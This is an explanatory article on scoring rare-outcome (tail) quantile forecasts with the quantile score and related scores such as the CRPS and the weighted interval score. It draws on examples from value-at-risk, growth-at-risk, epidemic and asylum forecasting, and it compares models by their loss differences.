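# Scoring forecasts of rare outcomes with the quantile score, and comparing models by their cumulative loss

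## Tail forecasts and how they are tested

A tail forecast gives a threshold that an uncertain quantity should cross only with a small, stated probability, such as the loss that a bank's trading book should exceed on only one day in a hundred, or the growth rate that an economy should fall below in only one quarter out of twenty. A single outcome cannot show such a forecast to be right or wrong, because the forecaster expects outcomes to cross the threshold now and then. Statisticians therefore judge tail forecasts over many occasions, usually by comparing two models. Each forecast receives a penalty, the quantile score, and a running total of the differences between the two models' penalties shows when one model gained on the other. Both tools are simple, but the comparison is difficult because most occasions carry hardly any information about the tail, and a short record may contain only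 two or three that do.

### From a distribution to a threshold

The daily return on a share index is the percentage change from one day's close to the next. Nobody knows tomorrow's return, but a model can assign probabilities to its possible values. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over future quantities or events. This is usually called a predictive distribution. For example, today's predictive distribution might be a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percent. One percent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the model gives the return a one-in-a-hundred chance of falling below −2.33 percent.

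That number is a quantile forecast, the value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. The probability is called the quantile level, written τ (tau), and here it is 0.01. Levels such as 0.05 and 0.01 describe the lower tail, while 0.95 and 0.99 describe the upper tail, which matters for risks such as high rivers or full hospitals. The median is the quantile at level 0.5.

The threshold changes with market conditions. If markets become more volatile and the model's standard deviation doubles, the 1 percent quantile drops to −4.65 percent. A quantile forecast does not require a normal distribution, or any formula for the whole distribution. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) includes historical simulation among the models it compares. This method uses the last 250 or 500 returns as the forecast distribution for the next day's return. With 250 returns, the 1 percent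 quantile depends on the two or three worst days of the past year.

An exceedance is a day on which the return falls below the threshold or, for an upper-tail forecast, rises above it. Bank regulators call it an exception. Suppose a rival model puts its 1 percent quantile for the same day at −1.88 percent. The forecast further out in the tail is the more conservative and the one nearer the centre is the bolder, so −2.33 is conservative here and −1.88 is bold. These terms describe only position, not accuracy. If the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent is correct, the bolder forecast is much too bold. A threshold 1.88 standard deviations out covers only 97 percent of normally distributed outcomes, according to the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, a chapter of the international standards for bank capital. The bolder forecast therefore produces three times as many exceedances,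 although the two forecasts differ by less than half a percentage point of return. But if the true standard deviation were 0.8 percent, the bolder forecast would be almost exactly right and its rival too conservative.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If forecasts of the 0.01 quantile are calibrated, outcomes fall below them on about one day in a hundred. A calibrated predictive distribution has this agreement at every level. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) includes a common check, which plots the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile against the quantile's level. Calibrated forecasts give a line close to the diagonal.

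Calibration alone does not make a good forecaster, as a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows. In each of 10,000 rounds, the outcome comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, whose centre shifts at random from round to round. An ideal forecaster knows the current centre and issues that exact curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the centre and issues the same wide long-run distribution every time, much as one might predict tomorrow's temperature from the record of past years. Both are calibrated, and in the long run outcomes fall below each forecaster's 1 percent quantile in one round out of a hundred. Yet the climatological quantile is always −3.29, while the ideal forecaster's is −1.33 when the centre is +1 and −3.33 when the centre is −1, so only the ideal quantile falls when low outcomes become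 more likely. The climatological forecast is less sharp, meaning that its predictive distribution is less concentrated, and Gneiting and colleagues want forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Counting exceedances cannot detect this difference, so comparisons of tail forecasts use a score.

Organisations issue tail forecasts where rare bad outcomes do the most damage. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank that calculates its capital requirement with its own model must compare each day's trading result with its 99 percent value-at-risk, a tail quantile of that result. Central banks and the International Monetary Fund study growth-at-risk, a low quantile, often the 5th percentile, of the forecast distribution of economic growth. The idea borrows from value-at-risk, according to *Words Matter* (2025), a study that uses company texts to predict downturns.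 Epidemic forecasters also publish outer quantiles, and Coelho gives 99 percent intervals for electricity demand and prices. Weather services have issued such forecasts the longest. Gneiting and colleagues described the search for good probabilistic forecasts as a driving force in meteorology over the two decades before their paper.

### Testing on later data

A model nearly always fits the data it was estimated on better than it predicts new data, and the gap can be very large. In *Reading the Room with AI*, Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) forecast the distribution of American economic growth from 123 economic and financial series. They write that an unrestrained quantile regression "fits the sample and forecasts nothing" with that many predictors and a few hundred quarters of data.

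Out-of-sample testing guards against this. The tester picks a past date, the forecast origin, and fits the model only to data from before that date. The model then forecasts the next period, and the tester scores the forecast against what happened. The tester moves the origin forward one period and repeats the procedure until the data run out. The scored periods make up the out-of-sample window. The origin moves because a test from a single origin can be badly misleading. The software guide *Rolling Origin* points out that in such a test, an outlier or a sudden shift in level may let a poor model beat a more suitable one.

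At each new origin, the tester has to decide how much past data to use. Expanding estimation uses all the data available. Ortiz and Rodrigo's main data begin in 1973 and their origins run from the end of 2007 to the start of 2025, so their estimation sample grows from about 35 years to about 52. Rolling estimation uses a fixed number of observations, dropping the oldest as each new one is added. Coelho refits models of share-index volatility every 20 days on the last 1,000 returns, roughly four years of trading. A short window lets a model adapt when market behavior changes, but it leaves fewer extremes to learn from, since 1,000 returns contain only about ten below their own 1 percent quantile. The scarcity of extremes therefore makes models harder to estimate as well as to test, and neither method is right for every series.

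A forecast of growth over the next four quarters should be estimated only on four-quarter stretches that had ended by the forecast origin, and Ortiz and Rodrigo restrict their estimation accordingly. They also chose their benchmark's settings using 92 earlier targets, the last of which ended in 2007, so that no result from the test window could influence the choice. Trying many settings on the test window and reporting the best amounts to fitting the model to that window. Statistical offices revise growth figures for years, so a strict test uses the figures as they stood at the time. Ortiz and Rodrigo use today's figures for their main results and repeat the exercise with the historical ones as a check.

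### Forecasts that overlap

Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2024) note in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* that quantile forecasts over several horizons have become an important output of financial institutions, central banks and international organisations. When forecasts look several periods ahead, their targets can overlap, which makes them weaker evidence. Ortiz and Rodrigo, for example, predict average growth over the next four quarters and make a new forecast every quarter. Their forecast from the last quarter of 2007 covers all of 2008, and the next one covers the last three quarters of 2008 and the first of 2009. One disastrous quarter therefore enters four targets in a row and can cause four exceedances that reflect a single event.

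A small calculation shows what this costs. Suppose growth in each quarter were independent of growth in every other. Targets one quarter apart would then have a correlation of 3/4, targets two apart 1/2, targets three apart 1/4, and targets further apart none. The usual formula for the number of independent observations that would estimate an average equally well divides the sample size by one plus twice the sum of these correlations:

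70 / (1 + 2 × (3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4)) = 70 / 4 = 17.5

Real growth is not independent from quarter to quarter, so this is only a guide, but it is close to Ortiz and Rodrigo's statement that their 70 targets amount to about twenty independent observations.

Even ideal forecasts overlap when they are made *k* periods ahead, so errors up to *k* − 1 periods apart can depend on each other. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) credits this result to the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. Statistical tests try to account for this dependence. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine learning with an older economic model, widens its estimate of the uncertainty to include the correlation between errors at those distances. This correction makes the estimate more realistic but does not add observations.

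### Benchmark, candidate and loss difference

Most tests compare a new forecaster, the candidate, with a benchmark. The benchmark is either the model already in use or a simple standard that any candidate ought to beat. Climatological forecasts are often the benchmark. Ortiz and Rodrigo use four benchmarks, ranging from a regression on current growth alone to one that adds an index of financial conditions and the full set of 123 series. Each of their candidates adds a single new signal to one of these benchmarks.

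A signal that beats a regression on two variables may only contain information found in other public data, so Ortiz and Rodrigo built the richer benchmarks.

On each occasion the tester computes the loss of both forecasts and subtracts:

loss difference = benchmark's loss − candidate's loss

Lower loss is better, so a positive difference (benchmark minus candidate) favours the candidate. If the benchmark's loss on some day is 0.0233 and the candidate's is 0.0188, the difference is +0.0045. The order of subtraction varies between papers, and the meaning of the sign varies with it. Ortiz and Rodrigo, for example, subtract the other way round in their statistical tests.

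### How few exceedances a short record holds

The expected number of exceedances of a correct lower-tail forecast is the number of occasions times the quantile level. On average, a correct 1 percent quantile forecast has 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceedances in a year of about 250 trading days, and a correct 5 percent quantile forecast has 70 × 0.05 = 3.5 exceedances in 70 quarters. For comparison, about 125 of the 250 daily returns should fall below a correct median forecast.

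Small counts also vary more in relative terms. If the days are independent, the number of exceedances in *n* days has a standard deviation of √(*n*τ(1 − τ)). Over 250 days, this is about 8 for the median, or 6 percent of the expected 125 exceedances. For the 1 percent quantile it is about 1.6, or 63 percent of the expected 2.5. When τ is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(*n*τ), so it depends mainly on the expected number of exceedances, *n*τ.

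The Basel Committee's guidance works out what a supervisor can infer from a year's count of exceedances about whether a bank's 1 percent threshold is correct. The columns below show three cases that could be true.

| Exceedances in 250 days | True chance 1% a day | True chance 2% a day | True chance 3% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54.3% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 or 4 | 34.9% | 31.7% | 10.9% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 56.1% | 87.2% |

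A correct threshold has no exceedances in 8.1 percent of years and five or more in about one year out of nine. A threshold that is exceeded twice as often as it should be still has four or fewer exceedances in 44 percent of years. Exactly three exceedances is only about one and a half times as likely under the correct threshold as under the other, so a count of three is almost no evidence that the threshold is correct. The Committee acknowledges that such tests have limited power to distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones.

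These probabilities assume that the days are independent, which is often not true in markets. According to the guidance, a model can have several exceedances within a short time when volatility jumps, all for the same reason. Ten exceedances in one crash therefore provide less evidence about the model than ten in separate months.

Both the small count and the overlap affect growth forecasts. If 70 overlapping targets are worth about twenty independent ones, the expected number of independent exceedances at the 5 percent level is about one, and the chance of seeing none is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 percent. Ortiz and Rodrigo's window has the financial crisis at its start and the pandemic in its middle, so its evidence about the lower tail probably comes from those two episodes.

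Comparisons of two forecasters have the same problem. Coelho shows that the difference in loss between two tail forecasts is known in advance unless the outcome falls beyond at least one of them. The effective sample therefore consists of these exceedances. An expected 100 exceedances at the 1 percent level requires 10,000 trading days, or 40 years. For quarterly growth at the 5 percent level, it requires 2,000 quarters, or 500 years.

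## How the quantile score works at one level

The quantile score is a penalty proportional to the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The rate depends on the side on which the outcome falls. For a forecast q at quantile level tau and an outcome y:

score = tau × (y − q) if y is at or above q

score = (1 − tau) × (q − y) if y is below q

A forecast that hits the outcome exactly scores zero, and lower is better. In the earlier example, the two 1 percent thresholds for tomorrow's share-index return were −2.33 percent (the conservative forecast) and −1.88 percent (the bolder one). If the index does not move, the conservative forecast scores 0.01 × 2.33 = 0.0233 and the bolder one 0.0188. If the index falls by 4 percent, they score 0.99 × 1.67 = 1.65 and 0.99 × 2.12 = 2.10. The conservative forecast therefore scores 0.0045 higher on the quiet day and about 0.45 lower on the bad one,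 so one such fall offsets the difference from 99 quiet days.

The two rates express how much worse it is to be wrong on one side than on the other. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018) explain this for users of weather forecasts in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*. Suppose the operator of an electricity grid must buy reserve power in advance at 5 euros a unit, and loses 100 euros for each unit it falls short. Each surplus unit wastes 5 euros. Each missing unit loses the operator 100 euros but saves the 5 euros it would have cost, a net loss of 95. Dividing by 100 gives 0.05 and 0.95, the two rates of the quantile score at level 0.95, so the operator should buy the 95 percent quantile of the amount needed. In general, the right level is one minus the ratio of the unit cost to the unit loss.

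### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected score

Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome falls below q, and suppose that a forecaster raises q by a tiny amount d. If the outcome lies below q, the forecast was already too high, and the score grows by (1 − tau) × d. If the outcome lies above q, the forecast has moved closer to it, and the score shrinks by tau × d. Weighting each change by its probability gives the change in the expected score:

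(1 − tau) × d × F(q) − tau × d × (1 − F(q)) = d × (F(q) − tau)

The slope of the expected score is therefore F(q) − tau. Raising the forecast lowers the expected score below the true quantile, where F(q) is smaller than tau, and increases it above the quantile. The minimum is where F(q) = tau, which is the definition of the quantile. The distribution doesn't have to be normal, but it must have a finite mean.

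A score with this property is consistent for the quantile, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected score by reporting the true quantile. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, traces this result to books on decision theory from the 1960s and uses a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset value to show what happens when the score doesn't match the quantity being forecast. A statistician who knew the process reported the true mean each day, while a pessimist always reported 0.05. The statistician's average absolute error was 0.97, slightly higher than the pessimist's 0.96. Absolute error is twice the quantile score at level 0.5, so it is consistent for the median, which is well below the mean in this lopsided distribution. A forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but reported the median had an average absolute error of 0.86.

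Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett used the same property to develop quantile regression in 1978. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared errors, and so estimates the mean of the outcome given the predictors. Koenker and Bassett replaced the squared error with the two-rate penalty, so the fitted line estimates a quantile instead. At level 0.05, about one observation in twenty lies below the line. Many growth-at-risk models are quantile regressions, so economists often use the same formula to estimate a model and to test it.

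### The cost of bold and conservative errors

Adding up the slope between the true quantile q* and some other forecast q gives the expected price of being wrong:

expected score of q − expected score of q* = the integral from q* to q of (F(y) − tau) dy

The expected quantile score of a forecast q exceeds that of the true tau-quantile q* by the area between F, the outcome's cumulative distribution function, and a horizontal line at height tau, measured from q* to q. This excess is positive whether the forecast is too high or too low. Close to q*, it is roughly half the outcome's density at q* times the square of the error, so halving a small error cuts the excess to about a quarter.

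For a standard normal outcome, the expected score is φ(q) + q × (F(q) − tau), where φ(q) is the height of the bell curve at q. At level 0.05 the true quantile is −1.645. The table compares it with two pairs of wrong forecasts, each with one forecast below the true quantile and one the same distance above it.

| Forecast | Chance of an exceedance | Expected score | Excess over the true quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
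| −3.00 | 0.1% | 0.1504 | 0.0472 |
| −2.09 | 1.8% | 0.1111 | 0.0080 |
| −1.645 | 5.0% | 0.1031 | 0 |
| −1.20 | 11.5% | 0.1161 | 0.0130 |
| −0.29 | 38.6% | 0.2851 | 0.1820 |

An error of 0.445 raises the expected loss by 0.0130 if the forecast is too bold and by 0.0080 if it is too conservative. With an error of 1.355, the increase is almost four times as large on the bold side as on the conservative side. This happens because the integral adds up the distance between F and 0.05. As a forecast moves outward, F can fall only from 0.05 to zero, so each extra unit of caution adds at most 0.05 to the loss. As it moves towards the centre, F climbs towards 1, so a unit of boldness can add up to 0.95.

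Being too bold therefore raises the expected score more than being too cautious does. But the forecast of −1.20 scores lower than the correct one on about 89 percent of occasions, so it can easily look better over a short record.

### A correct exceedance rate is not enough

Suppose a forecaster of the same standard normal outcome announces a 5 percent threshold of −100 on nineteen days and +100 on the twentieth, then repeats the cycle. Outcomes fall below the threshold on exactly one day in twenty, so the forecasts look perfect to anyone who only counts exceedances. Their average score is (19 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 100) / 20 = 9.5, about 92 times that of the constant forecast −1.645.

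Real forecasts show milder versions of this. Fosten and colleagues tested whether value-at-risk forecasts for the S&P 500 share index were autocalibrated, meaning that among all the days with a given forecast, that forecast is the correct quantile. The forecasts came from a GARCH model, in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and today's squared return. They were not autocalibrated, as the model tended to understate risk in calm periods and overstate it in stressful ones. These two errors partly cancel in a total count of exceedances, but both raise the score.

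Since the score mixes several qualities, statisticians split its average into parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, calculate the parts from three average scores. The first is the score of the original forecasts. For the second, they run a quantile regression of the outcomes on the forecasts and score the fitted values, which are the forecasts after the best straight-line correction in hindsight. The third is the score of a constant forecast, the quantile of all the outcomes in the sample. Miscalibration is how much the correction improves the score. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant, so it measures how well the forecasts separate dangerous days from safe ones. Uncertainty is the score of the constant, which is the same for every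 forecaster.

The best correction for the forecaster who alternates between −100 and +100 ignores the forecasts, so discrimination is zero. Uncertainty is 0.103, and miscalibration is the remaining 9.4. The climatological forecaster from the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery also has zero discrimination, but it has no miscalibration. The centre and the noise in that simulation each have variance 1, so the climatological score at level 0.05 is √2 × 0.1031 = 0.146. The ideal forecaster scores 0.103, and its discrimination is the difference of 0.043.

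Dimitriadis and Puke applied the split to 1 percent value-at-risk forecasts for S&P 500 futures on 3,617 days from 2008 to the start of 2022. Historical simulation used the last 250 returns. The GARCH model used daily returns, and the HAR model used price movements within the day, averaged over the past day, week and month.

| Method | Share of days with an exceedance | Average score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
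|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.3% | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |
| GARCH | 1.8% | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
| HAR | 2.3% | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |

Uncertainty is 5.579 for all the models. Historical simulation comes closest to the correct exceedance rate of 1 percent but has by far the worst score. It reacts slowly, so its threshold does little to distinguish dangerous days from others. A standard test of the exceedance count rejects GARCH and HAR but not historical simulation. Tests that also consider whether exceedances occurred on each of the previous four days reject all three. Dimitriadis and Puke see a potentially serious flaw in bank regulation, because a supervisor who relies on counts may accept the least informative model. A straight-line correction would remove HAR's miscalibration, but it could not give historical simulation the information it lacks.

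Differences between such parts may be due to chance, and forecasters had no formal test for comparing them until Dimitriadis and Puke developed one. They derive how the estimated parts vary in large samples and use the result to test whether two forecasters have equal miscalibration or equal discrimination. The usual normal approximation fails when a part is truly zero, so they combine several tests conservatively. In 5,000 simulated samples of 500 observations, when two forecasters differed in only one part, the new tests detected the difference more often than the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average loss difference by its standard error and so is affected by noise in both parts.

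The tests become weaker at extreme levels. In one design at level 0.01, the discrimination test also falsely detected differences more often than it should have, which Dimitriadis and Puke attribute to the small sample. Splitting the score shows where a difference comes from, but 500 observations still contain only about five outcomes below their 1 percent quantile.

### Other scores with the same minimum

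The quantile score is one of a family of consistent scores, all of which Gneiting describes. Replacing q and y in the formula with g(q) and g(y), for any increasing function g, gives a score whose expected value is still lowest at the true quantile. If g is the logarithm, for example, the score depends on the ratio of forecast to outcome instead of the difference, which may suit river flows or hospital admissions better. A critic can therefore object that ranking models by the ordinary quantile score depends on an arbitrary choice of g.

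*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that every consistent quantile score is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each threshold. An elementary score treats a forecast above its threshold as a prediction that the outcome will exceed it. The penalty is 1 − tau if the forecast is above the threshold but the outcome is not, tau if the outcome is above it but the forecast is not, and zero otherwise. The ordinary quantile score gives every threshold the same weight. This also explains the excess-loss integral. At a threshold y between the true quantile and the forecast, the forecast is on the wrong side of y, which raises the expected penalty by the gap between F(y) and tau, and the integral adds up these increases.

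Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two wrong forecasts. In the normal example, the conservative forecast of −2.09 ranks above −1.20 because its excess is 0.0080, against 0.0130. If g rises twice as steeply below −1.645 as above it, thresholds in the far tail count double. The conservative forecast's excess becomes 0.0160, and it ranks below −1.20. The exact forecast still ranks first under both scores, since both are consistent.

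*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that different scores are guaranteed to rank two forecasters the same way if both use correct models without estimation error and one knows everything the other knows. Otherwise, the ranking may depend on the score. Patton simulated 10,000 daily returns and compared a forecaster who knew the changing mean with one who knew the changing volatility. At level 0.05, the volatility forecaster won under every score in the family that Patton tried. At level 0.25, the winner depended on the score, and it switched close to the setting that gives the ordinary quantile score. The ranking at level 0.05 probably held across scores because volatility matters so much more than the mean for extreme returns, but a simulation of one process cannot show that tail rankings are robust in general.

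Patton concludes that whoever asks for forecasts should announce the exact score in advance. The ordinary quantile score is a natural choice when costs grow in proportion to the size of the miss, as they do for the grid operator. When nobody knows the costs, a Murphy diagram helps. Ehm and colleagues use this name for a plot of each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every consistent score. If the curves cross, the diagram shows which thresholds favour which forecaster. When one forecast always lies between the other and the true quantile, its expected score is at least as good under every consistent score.

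### Why not score only the extremes?

Almost all the information in a tail comparison comes from the rare exceedances, but comparing forecasters only on the days when they occur doesn't work. *Forecaster's Dilemma*, by Sebastian Lerch and colleagues, shows why with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution in which a third of the variance was predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part, another always forecast zero, and an "extremist" knew the predictable part and added 2.5 to it.

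| Forecaster | Average absolute error, all cases | Average absolute error, outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all cases but the best on the 5 percent with the highest outcomes. When only a third of the variance is predictable, an outcome of 3 is mostly due to luck, and the best forecasts made before such outcomes average 1. The extremist's forecasts average 3.5, which is closer to 3. Scoring only the extreme outcomes therefore makes a good forecaster look too cautious. The effect shrinks when outcomes are highly predictable, because good forecasts are then already close to the extreme outcomes.

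Scoring quantile forecasts only on days with bad outcomes favors forecasts that are too low. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and a supervisor scores 5 percent forecasts only on days when the outcome falls below the correct forecast, −1.645. The forecast with the lowest expected score is then −2.81, the 5 percent quantile of those bad outcomes. It scores 0.052 on average on the selected days, against 0.397 for the correct forecast. Over all days it scores 0.141, 37 percent worse than the correct forecast's 0.103. The small penalty on quiet days discourages forecasters from setting the threshold far too low, which would otherwise add almost nothing to their score.

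People often judge forecasts this way. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone had predicted the rush. The stakes were much higher in 2012, when an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Prosecutors accused the scientists of failing to warn the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. If people review forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster's safest policy is to predict one every time.

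An evaluator can still focus on dangerous periods by choosing them from the forecasts. If a forecaster is autocalibrated, the days on which the announced threshold lay below −3 percent are a fair sample, because the choice does not depend on what happened next. Another remedy is to keep every day and give more weight to extreme thresholds. Lerch and colleagues did this with the CRPS, a score for a whole predictive distribution, by counting only thresholds above 1.64. The informed forecaster then scored 0.018, the forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The quantile score at a tail level is similar in that it penalizes misses in the tail heavily but still counts every quiet day.

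## Scoring several levels together

Many forecasters publish a set of quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of US deaths and hospital admissions from many research teams, asked each team for 23 quantiles, at levels from 0.01 to 0.99. To rank the teams, one has to combine the 23 quantile scores for each forecast into one number, usually by taking a plain average. This average rewards honest forecasts but depends very little on the tail levels.

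### A forecast scored by hand

Suppose a hospital forecasts next week's admissions with five quantiles. The table shows each quantile's score for two possible outcomes, calculated with the formula for a single level.

| Level | Forecast | Score if 110 patients arrive | Score if 180 patients arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 120 | 2.5 | 45 |
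| 0.95 | 160 | 2.5 | 19 |
| Average | | 4 | 27 |

In the bad week, admissions exceed even the highest quantile, but that level adds only 19 to a total of 135. The forecast at level 0.25 adds 25 because it is five times as far from the outcome as the highest quantile is.

Epidemiologists often work with intervals instead, and Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score them. A central 90 percent interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, and should miss the outcome with probability α = 0.1. For an interval from l to u:

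interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

The first term penalises width and the second penalises misses, more steeply for intervals that should miss less often. If 180 patients arrive, the 90 percent interval from 60 to 160 scores 100 + 20 × 20 = 500, and the 50 percent interval from 80 to 120 scores 40 + 4 × 60 = 280. Each score equals the sum of the two endpoints' quantile scores multiplied by 2/α, which for the wider interval is (6 + 19) × 20 = 500.

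The weighted interval score combines K intervals and the median. It multiplies each interval score by α/2, adds half the absolute error of the median, and divides the total by K + 1/2. Here K is 2:

(0.05 × 500 + 0.25 × 280 + 0.5 × 80) / 2.5 = 54

Since the weights cancel the factor 2/α, the weighted interval score is exactly twice the average quantile score of 27. Publications differ on whether to include this factor of two. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged quantile scores without doubling them, according to Bracher and colleagues. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025) doubles the quantile score itself.

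The weighted interval score also shows why a forecast did badly. Of the 54 points, 6 come from the width of the intervals and 48 from underprediction, meaning that admissions were higher than forecast. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, warn that a large underprediction part does not prove systematic bias, because a well-calibrated forecaster can also have unequal underprediction and overprediction parts.

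### The link to the CRPS

Averaging over every level between 0 and 1, instead of five or 23, gives half the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This score is usually defined through thresholds. At each threshold x, the forecast distribution gives a probability F(x) that the outcome will be at or below x. The CRPS compares this probability with 1 if the outcome y did fall there and 0 if it did not, then adds up the squared gaps:

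CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx = 2 ∫ (quantile score at level tau) dtau

The second equality follows from the elementary scores that make up the quantile score. If the outcome is below a threshold x, each quantile forecast above x gets a penalty of 1 − tau. These forecasts have levels between F(x) and 1, so their penalties integrate to (1 − F(x))²/2. If the outcome is above x, the forecasts at levels between 0 and F(x) get penalties of tau, which integrate to F(x)²/2. In both cases, doubling the result gives the squared gap at x. Over all thresholds, the squared gaps integrate to the CRPS, and the doubled penalties integrate to twice the integrated quantile score.

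The CRPS is proper, which is the equivalent of consistency for a whole distribution. Any sum of quantile scores with non-negative weights is also proper for the quantiles at the chosen levels, because each term is consistent.

### How little the tail counts

For a standard normal outcome, the lowest expected quantile score a forecast can attain is the height of the bell curve at the true quantile. This is 0.399 at level 0.5, 0.175 at 0.1, 0.103 at 0.05 and 0.027 at 0.01. A 1 percent improvement at the median therefore changes the average score across levels about as much as a 15 percent improvement at level 0.01.

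The Hub's levels are closer together near the extremes, which gives the tails a little more weight. Six of the 23 levels lie at 0.05 or below, or at 0.95 or above. They make up 26 percent of the levels but only 6.5 percent of the expected total for a perfect normal forecast. In the CRPS, which treats all levels evenly, the levels below 0.05 contribute 1 percent of the total. Heavier-tailed outcomes raise these shares, but the central levels still contribute most of the total in most applications.

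The central quantiles can determine which forecast scores better even when the outcome is extreme. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a case count, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If the count turns out to be 190, the second forecast has the better weighted interval score, 88 against 104, because its quantiles are generally closer to 190. The first forecast has the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, because its tail is slightly heavier. Neither ranking is wrong, but a user who mainly wants to know how seriously each forecaster took the possibility of 190 cases will not learn it from the weighted interval score.

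### Weights and blocks of levels

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, multiply the quantile score at each level by a weight before integrating. The score stays proper as long as the evaluator fixes the weights without looking at the outcomes. The last column below shows the share of a perfect normal forecast's expected score that comes from levels under 0.05 after weighting.

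| Emphasis | Weight at level tau | Share from levels under 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the CRPS) | 1 | 1.0% |
| Centre | tau(1 − tau) | 0.2% |
| Both tails | (2tau − 1)² | 4.0% |
| Lower tail | (1 − tau)² | 3.1% |
| Upper tail | tau² | below 0.01% |

These weights shift the emphasis only slightly. The lower-tail weight triples the lowest levels' share of the total, but only to about 3 percent. A model can therefore win on the "lower tail" version because of its forecasts at levels 0.2 or 0.3.

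A stricter method scores only a block of extreme levels. Zens and Bijak (2026), in *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models*, did this for monthly asylum applications in the 27 EU countries, where having too few reception places is worse than having too many. Their upper-tail score integrates the quantile score from level 0.90 to level 0.999, using 16 levels. They fitted each of 57 models to 113 months of data at a time and tested one-month forecasts on 100 later months per country. Compared with a simple benchmark model with constant volatility and no links between countries, the best model for each country reduced the CRPS by about 10 percent on average, the quantile score at level 0.95 by about 25 percent and the upper-tail score by about 23 percent.

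The choice of score affected which model ranked best as well as the size of the gain. In 18 of the 27 countries, the model with the best CRPS did not have the best upper-tail score. Some of this is probably luck, because Zens and Bijak chose the best of 57 models using only 100 months. In that many months, a correct forecast has one expected exceedance at level 0.99 and 0.1 at level 0.999. Zens and Bijak also measured the gain on the same months, so the reported gains are too large as estimates of future performance.

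Some levels in a block also contribute much more to its score than others. For a normally distributed outcome, levels between 0.90 and 0.95 would contribute 71 percent of the expected upper-tail score, and levels above 0.99 only about 1.4 percent. Asylum applications have heavier tails than a normal distribution, but an evaluator who cares about the 99th percentile should still report its score separately.

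Tail weights do not guarantee calibration in the tail either. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) call a forecaster tail-calibrated if it predicts both how often outcomes cross a high threshold and how far beyond it they go. Three kinds of model for British wind speeds, from simple formulas to neural networks, all failed this test when trained in the standard way. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training score made forecasts more reliable for extreme winds but worse for ordinary winds. A weighted average can hide this trade-off, so exceedances are worth checking alongside the score.

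### Ratios to a benchmark

Another way to stop the centre from dominating is to compare the models at each level separately. The relative score is the candidate's average score divided by the benchmark's on the same occasions, and the skill score is one minus this ratio. If the benchmark averages 0.030 at level 0.01 and the candidate 0.024, the relative score is 0.8 and the skill score is 20 percent. This is easy to compare with, for example, a 1 percent gain at the median.

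Dividing the scores day by day and then averaging the ratios can give a very different result from averaging the scores first and then dividing. The two earlier forecasts of a share-index return, the conservative −2.33 percent and the bolder −1.88 percent, have equal total scores over 99 days without movement and one day with a fall of 4 percent, so their relative score is 1. But the bolder forecast's score is about 0.81 times the conservative one's on each quiet day and 1.27 times on the bad day. Averaging these daily ratios gives 0.81, which makes the bolder forecast look 19 percent better. This average ignores how much larger the scores are on the bad day, which matters most in a tail comparison.

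Averaging the ratios across levels also amounts to choosing weights. Each level's weight is the inverse of the benchmark's score at that level, so for the normal outcome, level 0.01 counts 15 times as much as the median. This gives the tail more influence, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few exceedances. Reporting each level's ratio separately avoids the problem, although the ratio at level 0.01 is still much less certain than the one at the median.

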